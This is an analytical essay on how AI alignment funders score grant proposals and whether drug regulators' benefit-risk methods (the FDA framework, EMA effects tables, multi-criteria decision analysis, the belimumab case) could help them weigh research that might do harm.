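# How funders can score alignment proposals that might do harm

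## How alignment funders score proposals today, and why some grants may do harm

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines the field slightly more widely, to include avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, distinguishes two ways a system can fail to act as intended. Its developers may give it an objective that does not capture what they want, or the objective may leave many solutions open and training may settle on one that does well on familiar cases but goes wrong on new ones. Much of the work is practical, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory or looking inside a model for the mechanisms behind it.

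Governments, AI companies and philanthropies all fund alignment research, often together. The backers of AISI's Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025, include Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million on a single round, which it announced in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a round of up to $10 million with four partner organisations. There are also small funds whose typical grant supports one researcher for a few months.

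An alignment proposal is a request for money to do alignment research. Reviewers mostly ask whether the work is good and whether the team can do it. Their job is harder when the research might also do damage, because they must then weigh its benefits against its risks, much as a drug regulator decides whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its side effects. Regulators use a structured procedure for this, called benefit-risk assessment. Whether funders could borrow from it depends partly on how they already review proposals.

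### What it means for a grant to do harm

An alignment grant can do harm, which is worse than the usual risk that a research grant produces nothing. The most discussed way this can happen is through a capability side effect, which is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer.

One of the 60 projects in AISI's first cohort could advance both safety and capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Theirs should make the outcome of training easier to predict, and so perhaps easier to steer towards safe behaviour. According to AISI, they will also test whether changing one of the model's standard components can speed up training and improve performance. Faster training would help anyone trying to build a more capable model, whether or not they care about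 safety. The grant may still be a good one, since the gain in control may be worth far more, but a reviewer would need to assess both effects to judge it as a whole.

Some abilities are inherently useful for both good and harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, points out that a system which understands other agents well can both cooperate with them and deceive them more effectively. A system that can commit itself to keeping an agreement can also commit itself to carrying out a threat. Weak safety tests can do harm by giving false reassurance. If a dangerous model passes one, the developer may release it with more confidence than if there had been no test at all.

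Each such bad consequence is a harmful effect. Its size depends on the comparator, which is what would happen without the grant. If another laboratory would publish the same optimiser a few months later anyway, the grant causes little harm and little benefit.

People often run together three quantities here. Take an invented grant with three possible outcomes, measured against the comparator in arbitrary units:

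| Probability | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 30% | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| 10% | +10 | −110 | −100 |

The probability of a harmful effect is 40%, because some harm occurs in the last two lines. The probability of backfire, meaning that the project leaves the world worse overall than if nobody had funded it, is only 10%, because that happens only in the last line. Multiplying each possible effect by its probability and adding the results gives an expected effect of 6 + 1.8 − 10 = −2.2. This grant is therefore a bad bet, even though it has a 90% chance of doing more good than harm.

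If the worst net effect is −40 instead of −100, the expected effect rises to +3.8, even though both probabilities stay the same. A grant can also be more likely than not to backfire and still have a positive expected effect. For example, a 60% chance of −1 and a 40% chance of +10 give an expected effect of +3.4. A reviewer who reports "a 10% risk" therefore tells the funder very little without also saying what the harm would be and how large.

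Reviewers seldom know such numbers well. Suppose they can only say that the probability of the worst line in the table is between 5% and 10%, and the first line's probability falls by as much as the worst line's rises. The expected effect then ranges from +3.3 to −2.2, crossing zero at 8%. The reviewers face sign uncertainty, which means they don't know whether the project's expected effect is good or bad.

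Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, used the term to explain why the foundation held back from many policy goals. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he could not tell, for example, whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He also showed how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected effect of 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected effect falls to 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

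The sign in that example is not in doubt, since 20 is positive. Muehlhauser is accounting for a known chance of backfire. This is useful because a funder that demands a minimum return per dollar will reject the second grant while its expected effect is still well above zero. He added that he had met sign uncertainty more often in policy work than in grants for technical alignment research, though it occurred in both. That was one grantmaker's impression in 2020, when the models available to researchers were far weaker and a useful trick for controlling them was worth less to a company.

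Five years later, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's doubts and described how the foundation had responded. It had funded academic research, new institutions and training, and had deliberately backed grantees who disagreed with each other. Berger and Oehlsen now see more agreement about the worst risks but still much uncertainty about which policies would help, so they plan to try several approaches and adjust. Spreading grants this way keeps a funder from relying entirely on one mistaken theory, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular proposal might make things worse.

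### The scoring rules

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) lists five criteria that reviewers use to judge an applicant's first, short submission. The proposal must be relevant to the fund's research priorities, feasible within its time and budget, and innovative enough to go beyond incremental improvement. It must also be actionable, with tangible outputs and some route to use, and the team and its resources must look likely to deliver.

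None of the five criteria covers harm that the research might do. The phrase "potential risks" appears once, under feasibility, in a line about whether the work is technically and logistically possible. AISI probably meant risks to the project, such as a late dataset or a method that fails, rather than harm the project might cause.

The omission matters because most of the sorting took place at this stage. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with a total budget of £27 million. It therefore rejected roughly seven in eight applicants on the five criteria. The timetable in the guidance also gave AISI one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, between the deadline and the first decisions. Any method for estimating harm would have to be very quick to fit into that week, or else be used only on shortlisted proposals.

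The second stage left more room to consider harm. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned adviser, and then a panel independent of those advisers scored the result. AISI did not list the panel's criteria in the guidance, and it allowed each funder in the coalition to apply its own. Someone may well have raised the question of harm then, but the guidance did not require it.

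In February 2026, AISI expected to open a second round that summer. But it now says on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked differently. This small fund was part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. One fund manager took charge of each application, assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years and was 2.9 in 2023, when donations were short. The managers also had a rule against funding any project they believed to be net harmful in expectation, however much money they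 had.

That rule is about expected effect, and reviewers could record expected harm by giving a negative score. AISI's five criteria offered no way to do this. But a single score on the scale combines the size of the benefit, the size of the harm and the odds of each. A +3 could mean a modest, safe project or a brilliant one with a small chance of disaster, and later readers couldn't tell which. Averaging several reviewers' scores hides even more of this information. The managers also tried to be precise only near the threshold, so the difference between a −1 and a −4 probably meant little.

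The LTFF is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), about $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff, and its team expects most grants to return little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). The announcement includes no scoring scale or criterion for harm, though the team promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

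This way of giving comes from venture capital. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the LTFF's managers continue to work, points out in *Our grantmaking process* that an investor in a failed start-up loses only the stake, whereas a bad grant can be "actively harmful". The fund's managers therefore try to screen out grants with a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks. They are particularly concerned about work that could speed up AI progress significantly, which leaves less time to develop safeguards, and about safety-washing (by analogy with greenwashing), which makes dangerous AI look safe and breeds complacency.

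The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's process otherwise resembles the LTFF's, with the same scale and a threshold that its managers put at "likely" between 2.5 and 3. But its screen depends on the chance of a large harm, while the LTFF's depended on the balance of all effects, so a grant with an enormous upside and a real chance of disaster might pass the LTFF's screen and fail this one. The fund leaves its managers to decide how high a probability is "sufficiently high".

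Both funds have committed about $2 million each to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that the LTFF manager Oliver Habryka started in 2026. Evaluators there rank projects in the order they would fund them and mark where the money should move on to the next one. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, and those who like the same project share its cost. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), rules out any mechanism for blocking another funder's grant. An evaluator who expects a project to backfire can say so, and donors can read the argument before they commit any money. But the allocation treats that evaluator the same as one who is indifferent to the project, since both assign it zero dollars.

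Coefficient Giving has addressed harm by assessing how well applicants understand their projects' risks. Its AI policy programme, in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* (2025), judged applications "holistically" and listed "project risks" among the considerations. Staff wanted to see whether applicants had identified the significant ways a project could fail or do damage, and whether they could tell serious risks from trivial ones. This is sensible to check, but it measures the applicant's awareness, so a candid applicant with a dangerous project could do well. The first stage concentrated on three other considerations: the plan for reducing risk, the track record and strategic judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* closed on 25 January 2026, and the foundation has moved staff towards finding gaps and filling them on its own initiative. More open calls are likely,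 at no fixed date.

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks about harm most directly. Its *Assessment Criteria* lists "Risk" as one of five headings, alongside impact, feasibility, neglectedness and cost-effectiveness. Reviewers consider whether the project might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants manage those risks properly. Neglectedness is also relevant because it covers the comparator, meaning how likely very similar work would be without the grant. Proposals with significant commercial value tend to score lower on neglectedness. AISI, by contrast, offered its grantees access to venture capital for commercial alignment products.

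The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000 by the time of its *Research Grants 2025* (2025). The foundation publishes no weights and no scale for the risk heading, so an outsider cannot tell whether a serious worry leads it to reject a proposal or only counts slightly against it.

The foundation dropped the question about harm when it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA for the $10 million call of June 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals, including scientific quality, potential impact and whether the market would solve the problem unaided. Harm is not among them, although the last item lets individual funders add their own conditions. The AI company Thinking Machines has a shorter list for its own programme. It says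 in *Safety Research Grants* that it will judge proposals on relevance, feasibility, the validity of their measurements, and how simple and general the method is. Good safety research should produce general methods that others can easily reproduce, but those qualities would make the harm worse if the research turned out to be dangerous.

None of these funders publishes a numerical score for harm separate from its score for merit.

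### The argument over grantmakers' experience

In 2025, an AI policy advocate whose own organisation had been turned down by several of these funders argued that their process is informal because they lack experience. The advocate checked the public career profiles of AI safety staff at five institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, and found nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. In public homelessness programmes, where the advocate had worked, funders write a rubric with points for each criterion, recruit independent judges and publish the scores. The advocate argued that AI safety grantmakers might have arrived at something similar by trial and error, but they get almost no feedback. A malaria funder can count cases, but nobody can look up whether a paper on AI risk made a catastrophe less likely.

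Career profiles are weak evidence, and the count excluded people who worked on other causes at the same organisations. The complaint about feedback is stronger, since it would apply to experienced grantmakers too.

One fund manager answered that the LTFF had no common criteria because it wanted people with different principles. Another had once suggested a common unit, the micro-doom, defined as a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01% would score 100 micro-dooms. That manager later decided that correct estimates were too difficult and that managers would have to rely on their best guesses. The critic replied that even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate is better than none.

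*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* gives a fuller defence, though not in reply to the critic. It argues that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the technical work and rarely know any area deeply enough to back a promising idea that others overlook. The LTFF therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations and made grants on the side. This is a fair point about technical knowledge, since someone who has never trained a model will find it hard to spot a capability side effect. But running a consistent review is a different skill, and a fund can hire for both. The Transformative AI Fund has gone some way towards this. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, has worked in the charity sector for 16 years and led teams at Innovations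 for Poverty Action whose work included grantmaking.

Mainstream experience alone probably wouldn't have made much difference to how funders handle harm. AISI had written criteria, expert reviewers and a moderation board, but none of its five criteria covered harm. The LTFF had no rubric, yet its managers refused on principle to fund work they thought would do more harm than good. The critic suggested awarding points for meetings, papers, videos and laws per dollar, all things a funder would want more of.

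## How drug regulators weigh benefit against harm

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Since all drugs can have adverse effects, the FDA takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. Regulators and their advisers disagree about how much of that judgement should be expressed in numbers. The FDA mostly explains its judgement in words. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adds a table of data, and some decision analysts would like both agencies to calculate an overall score as well.

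### The FDA's framework

The FDA began work on a standard format in 2009, after outsiders had long pressed it to explain its decisions more clearly. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018) describes the result as a "structured, qualitative approach". In its current form, which FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out, it is a table with four rows:

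- **Analysis of Condition:** how serious the disease is and what it does to patients.
- **Current Treatment Options:** how well existing treatments work, and for whom they fail.
- **Benefit:** what the trials show the drug does, for whom and for how long.
- **Risk and Risk Management:** how severe, likely and reversible the harms are, and whether doctors could predict, monitor or prevent them.

Reviewers fill in two columns for each row. "Evidence and Uncertainties" holds the data and the gaps in it, and "Conclusions and Reasons" holds what the reviewers conclude and why. Suppose two of 800 trial patients developed liver damage within six months, and nobody followed the patients for longer. Both facts go in the first column. In the second, reviewers might write that the drug probably caused the damage and that monthly blood tests would catch it early. A reader who disagrees can then see whether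 they dispute the data or the inference. A final overview combines the four rows into a decision.

The first two rows describe the world without the new drug, which is the baseline for comparison. They also determine how much uncertainty the agency will accept. If a disease is serious and has no good treatment, the FDA may approve a drug while knowing less about its benefits and risks, and for rare diseases it may accept smaller trials. It is stricter about drugs for mild conditions that other drugs already treat, and about preventive medicines, because the people who take those may be healthy. Even when the need is severe, the company must provide substantial evidence that the drug works. A funder who regards AI risk as an emergency might be tempted to accept more uncertainty without also requiring substantial evidence that a proposal would work.

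Some of the harms in the fourth row fall on people who never take the drug. For opioid painkillers, the FDA considers misuse and accidental exposure among the wider public as well as side effects in patients. It also weighs benefit and harm across the whole intended population. If a drug would do more harm than good overall, and nobody can tell in advance which patients would benefit, the agency will refuse it even though some patients would take the risk.

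At the FDA's drug centre, each level of review can build on the benefit-risk summary from the level below. The official authorised to sign the decision completes the final version, which the agency publishes if it approves the drug. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*, companies and other outsiders considered these summaries useful but hard to find.

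The framework contains no scores or weights. Two reviewers could agree on every entry in the first column and still reach opposite decisions. The format has no rule for choosing between those decisions, but it does record where the reviewers disagreed.

### Effects tables and the eight steps

The EMA began its reform by clarifying its terms. Its researchers interviewed 55 staff at six national agencies, who meant quite different things by "benefit" and especially by "risk" (EMA, *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report*, 2011). Many of them did not distinguish the size of an effect from the uncertainty about whether a patient would experience it, according to Angelis and Phillips, in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (2020). Since 2009 the agency has therefore had its assessors write separately about favourable effects, unfavourable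 effects, and the uncertainty about each.

The effects table lists a drug's good and bad effects on one page, and the EMA has requested one for every new active substance since 2015. Each row gives one effect's definition, its unit, the results for the drug and the comparator, and a note on the strength of the evidence. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) gives an illustrative table for vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug. Half the patients on the drug went at least 30.5 months without their cancer progressing, against 19.3 months on placebo. Severe diarrhoea affected 10.8% of patients on the drug, against 2.0% on placebo, and serious disturbances of heart rhythm affected 13.4%, against 1.0%. According to the last column, the main study was short compared with how long patients would take the drug, so more heart problems might still appear.

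Rows should cover only effects that could appreciably change the balance. Assessors may start with too many and drop those that turn out not to matter. They also record the best and worst values that could realistically occur for each effect, which helps a reader judge whether a three-point improvement is large.

Much of this work is clerical, but it exposed embarrassing gaps. When the EMA team helped assessors build such tables for five drugs under review, the draft reports often lacked exact definitions of the effects, in a couple of cases even for the trial's main outcome. The assessors understood their own abbreviations, but anyone else had to search the web to find out what they meant.

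Around the table the EMA's researchers put a sequence of eight steps, which they adapted from a general guide to decision-making by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa. The initials spell PrOACT-URL:

1. **Problem.** Describe the drug, the disease and the decision, and say whether the difficulty lies mainly in uncertainty or in conflicting aims.
2. **Objectives.** State the purpose and list the favourable and unfavourable effects.
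3. **Alternatives.** List the options. These can include a lower dose, a shorter course or a restriction to certain patients, as well as approval and refusal.
4. **Consequences.** Record how each option performs on each effect. This is the effects table.
5. **Trade-offs.** Judge the balance between the good effects and the bad.
6. **Uncertainty.** Consider how that balance changes once doubts about the data come in.
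7. **Risk tolerance.** Decide how much risk is acceptable for this product, and say how that affected the judgement.
8. **Linked decisions.** Check for consistency with past decisions, and consider what precedent this one sets.

The eight steps require no arithmetic, and the 2011 report recommends them even for drugs that need no model. At step five, an assessor reviewing vandetanib must weigh eleven months of slower cancer progression against a one-in-eight increase in dangerous heart rhythms, using a table that lists both figures but gives no way to compare them.

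### Turning the table into a score

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) scores every effect on a common scale, weights the scores and adds them up. The 2011 report explains the method with an invented arthritis drug, Drug X, because the real drugs were confidential at the time. The options are a 200 mg dose, a 400 mg dose and a placebo.

Assessors begin by giving each effect a value scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Often the scale can be a straight line. If 0% of patients responding is worth 0 and 100% responding is worth 100, then a 35% response rate is worth 35. For Drug X's cancer risk, though, the scale is a curve. No cancers scores 100, a rate of 0.5% scores 50, 1% scores 20, 1.5% scores 5, and 2% or more scores 0. The first half a percentage point therefore lowers the score by 50 points and the last half by only 5, although each represents the same number of extra people with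 cancer. An assessor might defend the curve by saying that a drug with a 1.5% rate is already close to unacceptable, and someone else could reasonably object. Either way, the scale makes the judgement explicit, which is most of what the method's advocates want.

The group next sets the swing weights. A swing is the whole step from worst to best on one scale. The facilitator asks the group to compare swings in pairs, considering how big each difference is and how much they care about it. For Drug X, one of the two largest swings among the benefits was in the share of patients whose arthritis improved by at least 70%, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The largest among the harms was in the death rate, on a scale from 3% down to 0. After some difficulty, the assessors judged these two swings equal and gave both a weight of 100.

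That judgement sets an exchange rate between deaths and improvements. If three deaths per hundred patients matter as much as a hundred patients improving by 70%, then one death counts the same as about 33 such improvements. If the death scale had run only from 1% to 0 and still received a weight of 100, one death would have counted the same as a hundred improvements. A weight therefore has meaning only in relation to the range of its scale. People who weight "safety" or "efficacy" by general importance, without looking at the range, set exchange rates without knowing what they are.

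The computer then rescales the weights so that they sum to 100 and works out, for each option,

overall score = (w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₙ × vₙ) / 100,

where each w is a weight and each v is the option's value on that scale. Harms enter as safety, so an option gains points for the harms it avoids. Drug X scored 55 at 200 mg and 50 at 400 mg, and the placebo scored 44. A placebo always collects points this way, and a drug that scores below it leaves patients worse off by the group's own values. That does happen. Angelis and Phillips mention a model of treatments for overactive bladder in which two drugs came out worse than the placebo, because their modest benefits did not make up for their side effects.

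Adding up the values of effects works only if the effects are distinct and the value of one does not depend on the level of another. The assessment of Drug X did not meet the first condition. Its benefits included the shares of patients who improved by at least 20%, 50% and 70%, so a patient who improved by 70% was counted three times. The facilitator pointed this out, but the assessors thought the resulting balance looked realistic and kept it.

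The last step is sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs one by one to see which changes would reverse the decision. The harms of Drug X had a combined weight of 42.7 out of 100. The 200 mg dose ranked first at any weight between about 7 and about 74, so assessors could disagree widely about how much harm matters overall and still choose the same option. The result was more sensitive to the data. When the team moved the figures for joint damage by one standard deviation, against the drug and in favour of the placebo, the placebo ranked first. This was an unusually harsh test, because a standard deviation measures how much patients differ from each other, and a trial of any size estimates the average much more precisely than that.

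### Belimumab

Angelis and Phillips give the fullest public account of the method applied to a real drug, belimumab. It was the first new treatment in 56 years for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Early in 2011 the European assessors could not agree on it. They all thought its benefits were modest, but some favoured the 10 mg dose because it worked better, and others feared that it might cause serious harm that the trials had not detected. Five of them spent a day building a model with a facilitator, who also co-wrote the paper.

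They compared three options on nine effects:

| Effect | Weight | 10 mg | 1 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease activity down 4–6 points (% of patients) | 2.3 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Disease activity down more than 6 points (%) | 5.9 | 37 | 33 | 23 |
| Doctor's overall rating no worse (%) | 1.2 | 75 | 76 | 66 |
| No new flare-up in any organ system (%) | 3.5 | 75.2 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| Steroid dose substantially reduced (%) | 3.9 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 12.3 |
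| Severe flare-ups per patient per year | 39.1 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.51 |
| Potential serious adverse events (judged, 100 = safest) | 16.0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Life-threatening infections (%) | 23.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Hypersensitivity reactions (%) | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The group originally defined the first two rows as "at least 4 points" and "more than 6 points". This would have counted the most improved patients twice, which is the mistake in Drug X, so the group split the patients into separate bands.

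The overall scores were 38 for the 10 mg dose, 42 for the 1 mg dose and 40 for the placebo. These scores are close, which explains why the assessors had been stuck. Slightly raising the weight on hypersensitivity put the placebo first, and slightly lowering the weight on potential serious adverse events put the 10 mg dose first.

The data were less reliable than the decimal places in the scores suggest. The lower dose appears to cause more infections than the higher one, which appears to cause no more than the placebo. This pattern is odd for a drug that acts on the immune system and may well be chance, but infections had the second-largest weight in the model. The EMA's 2012 report also gives the hypersensitivity rate at 1 mg as 0.3%, while the 2020 paper gives 1.3%. That difference is worth 2.35 points, using the 2012 report's scale for the effect (0 to 2%) and the paper's weight of 4.7.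 The 1 mg dose's lead over the placebo is smaller than that.

The group broke the deadlock by changing the weight on potential serious adverse events, none of which had occurred in the trials. With that weight set to zero, the 10 mg dose moved into first place, and according to Angelis and Phillips, the assessors then agreed that its benefits sufficiently outweighed its risks.

The published figures for this reversal are inconsistent. Angelis and Phillips report new scores of 46 for the 10 mg dose, 33 for the 1 mg dose and 33 for the placebo, but then describe the 10 mg dose as six points ahead of the 1 mg dose. At a weight of 16, the row had contributed 0 points to the 10 mg dose, 14.4 to the 1 mg dose and 16 to the placebo. Subtracting those points leaves 38, 27.6 and 24 out of a possible 84, or roughly 45, 33 and 29 out of 100. So the 46 and the first 33 are right to within rounding, the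 placebo's 33 looks like a mistake, and the 10 mg dose led the 1 mg dose by 12 or 13 points. The 10 mg dose still ranks first, and its corrected lead supports Angelis and Phillips' argument more strongly than the six points they state.

### Is a harm that nobody has seen worth zero?

Setting the weight to zero was a good idea as an experiment, because it showed that the whole dispute depended on one row, which the group had apparently not discovered in hours of discussion. The group was also right to be suspicious of a row with no supporting data, because assessors who gave heavy weight to every harm they could imagine would never approve anything.

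Zero is much harder to defend as a final answer. The group had included the row because of the effects of existing lupus drugs, and the 2012 report adds that belimumab's mechanism could make infections more likely. The two accounts list slightly different dangers, but both include tumours, which can take far longer to appear than the 52 weeks at which the trials measured results. Trials are also bad at ruling out rare events. If a drug seriously harms 3 in every 1,000 patients, there is still about a 5% chance that a trial of 1,000 patients will include no cases. If it harms 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 37%.

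The assessors already knew the trial results when they chose a weight of 16. When they later changed it to zero, they had learned nothing new about the drug, but they had seen how the weight affected the answer. This is a little worrying, because a group that adjusts its inputs until the result feels right will generally get the result it wanted. The 2011 report presents this back-and-forth between model and intuition as a strength, and it can be one if someone asks for a reason each time an input changes.

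The group could have reached the same conclusion less drastically. An absence of cases is evidence about how likely a harm is, not how bad it would be, so they could have kept the weight and raised the 10 mg dose's score from 0 to reflect a smaller risk than they had first assumed. Judging by the published totals, a score of about 25 on this risk, against 90 for the 1 mg dose, would have brought the two doses level overall. Reducing the weight from 16 to about 12 would have had the same effect. Either change would have committed them to a claim that someone could check later, such as "we think this risk is about three-quarters as important as we did this morning". A weight of zero committed them to the view that the higher dose carried no extra risk of this kind, which probably none of them believed.

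The regulators didn't act as though they believed it. According to the EMA report, the drug was "Approved only for patients with high disease activity", which was not one of the three options in the model. In the official assessment, they also stressed the need for a long-term follow-up study.

The temptation to dismiss poorly measured harms goes well beyond this case. Angelis and Phillips observe that experts in such exercises are often happy to give less weight to effects with poor data. They offer this as a way of coping with weak evidence, but it affects harms more than benefits. Companies design trials to be large enough to detect the benefit, as the EMA team pointed out, so the major uncertainties are usually about harm. Discounting whatever is uncertain therefore favours approval. This would be even worse for a funder whose main worries are about things that have never happened.

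### Does any of this improve decisions?

Most of the evidence comes from people who already favoured the methods. The EMA's main test took place between October 2010 and February 2011 at agencies in France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each agency chose a drug it was then reviewing, and four to six of its staff and experts spent a day building a model. Belimumab was one of the five drugs, so its case cannot count as separate evidence.

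Participants answered 20 questions in the morning about their agency's usual process and the same 20 in the afternoon about the modelling session. Nineteen people completed both sets. The average rating rose on every question, by 1.12 points overall on a seven-point scale. The largest rise, 2.95 points, was for how easily people could test different perspectives.

These are satisfaction scores, which the people who ran the workshops collected after spending the day with the participants. Some of the questions were about things a model does by design, such as combining value and uncertainty into an overall balance. The workshops also had an impartial facilitator and gave everyone a turn to speak, and there was no comparison group with those advantages but no model. The agencies chose drugs they thought suited modelling. The exercise ran alongside the official reviews without affecting them,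 so it could not show whether modelling improved decisions. It did show that a group can finish a model in a day, which had been in some doubt.

The belimumab model had no direct influence on the EMA's committee on human medicines, which recommended approval three months later without having seen it. The assessors who had been at the workshop may have written a clearer report as a result, but outsiders can't tell. Angelis and Phillips concede that the influence of such models is generally hard to trace, because the committee meets in private and its public reports don't explain how it combines the evidence.

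Their best argument comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which either a clinician or a simple formula predicted how patients would behave, and the formulas did better. By 1996 there were 136 such comparisons, and only about 5% favoured the clinicians. People are bad at combining many pieces of information in their heads, so it makes sense to let them judge each piece and leave the adding to a computer. But the researchers in Meehl's studies could check the predictions against what the patients later did. If a group sets a swing weight that makes one death equal to 33 large improvements in arthritis, no later event will prove it wrong, so the studies give no reason to trust the weights that go into a formula.

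*Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) presents two real decisions as evidence that regulators have embraced MCDA. The FDA first used it when considering whether to approve ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, for people with coronary artery disease who had not had a heart attack. Experts weighted six effects, three of them kinds of bleeding, and the agency approved the new use for patients at high risk. In Europe, the manufacturer of the Gardasil vaccine submitted a model to support its use against anal cancer. Vaccination scored 66 and no vaccination 46, and changing the inputs made little difference.

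These cases show that regulators will look at a model, but not that the model changed the outcome. In the second case, the model came from a company with a product to sell. "Embraced" is also too strong, because the EMA accepts quantitative models but does not require them. *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19* attributes this to open questions about how best to use MCDA and how to analyse and communicate its results. The FDA's guidance, which came out after Chisholm and colleagues wrote, describes benefit-risk assessment as inevitably a "qualitative, subjective judgment". According to the guidance, further analysis may help with complex trade-offs, but its output is typically not useful in isolation and cannot make up for a badly designed set of trials. Pink Sheet reports that large drug companies have lobbied the agency for more than a decade to adopt a more quantitative approach.

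Researchers have done more to compare the methods with each other. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight of them to rimonabant, an obesity drug. It found that descriptive frameworks organised the evidence openly and systematically but could not include the weights that doctors or patients would give to each effect. All four authors work for Sanofi, which used to sell the drug. A comparison like this can show what each method leaves out, but not whether regulators who use it approve better drugs.

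No published study seems to compare regulators' decisions made with MCDA against decisions made without it. In 2011 the EMA team suggested a more modest test, comparing the public reports on drugs that had been modelled with reports on those that had not, to see which explained the decisions better. A stronger design would give the same file to several independent teams, half of them with a model, and measure how often the teams in each half agreed. Agreement doesn't show that a decision is right, but it is one of the few things researchers can measure when nobody can observe the right answer.

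The case for the simpler tools is stronger, mainly because they are meant to do less. An effects table is supposed to make the relevant facts visible, and any reader can check whether it does. In the field tests, making these tables exposed missing definitions in real reports.

### When to use numbers

The most recent general advice is *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), from a working group of regulators, companies and academics at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It recommends a structured framework for every drug and extra quantitative analysis for only some. If the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse, assessors should decide without the extra analysis. If the balance is marginal or very uncertain, they should use a model only if they have suitable data and a sound method that would clarify the balance. They should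 fix the plan of analysis in advance and disclose their inputs and assumptions. The final decision remains a "judgement call" on all the evidence.

Angelis and Phillips match the method to the complexity of the decision. They think words are enough for a drug with one or two benefits and minor side effects, an effects table with some numerical judgements works for up to roughly six to ten effects, and a full model is for longer lists or for assessors who disagree. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it leaves out data, which CIOMS rightly insists on considering. The decisions that most need help often have the worst evidence. Belimumab qualified for a full model because it was both complicated and disputed, but the row that decided the matter was based only on opinion.

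Assessors can still use numbers when the data are poor, because they have to make the judgement anyway and a weight of 16 at least gives a colleague something to object to. But they can't treat a two-point lead as a finding. CIOMS endorses a rule from an earlier European project that every benefit-risk assessment should include some kind of sensitivity analysis, which matters most when the inputs are guesses. The quality of the guesses hardly matters if every plausible guess leads to the same decision, and where the decision does change, the analysis shows assessors which guess to argue about.

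Reviewers' time is the other constraint. A one-day workshop for five people is a small effort for a drug that thousands of patients may take for years, and the EMA team estimated that the effort roughly halves once participants know what to expect. But those participants had already worked on a draft report about the drug, so the workshop was only the last part of a long review. A grant reviewer starts with a proposal of a few pages. Holding such a workshop for each of the 101 proposals that AISI shortlisted would have taken about 500 working days, not counting the reading.

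## Listing a proposal's possible benefits and harms

A grant reviewer can't hold a one-day modelling workshop for every proposal, but filling in an effects table takes much less time. A funder can use nearly the same columns as the EMA. The main difference is that the funder enters forecasts instead of results, because the project hasn't happened yet.

In an invented proposal, a university team asks for two years' funding to train language models to find errors in their own reasoning. The model works through a problem step by step, then marks one step as the first error, and the training rewards it for marking the right one. The team hopes that AI developers will use the method for oversight, because people can check a model's work more easily if the model flags its own mistakes. If the method doesn't work, the team will publish the reasons. But a model that can find its mistakes can often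 correct them too, so the same training might make models more capable in general.

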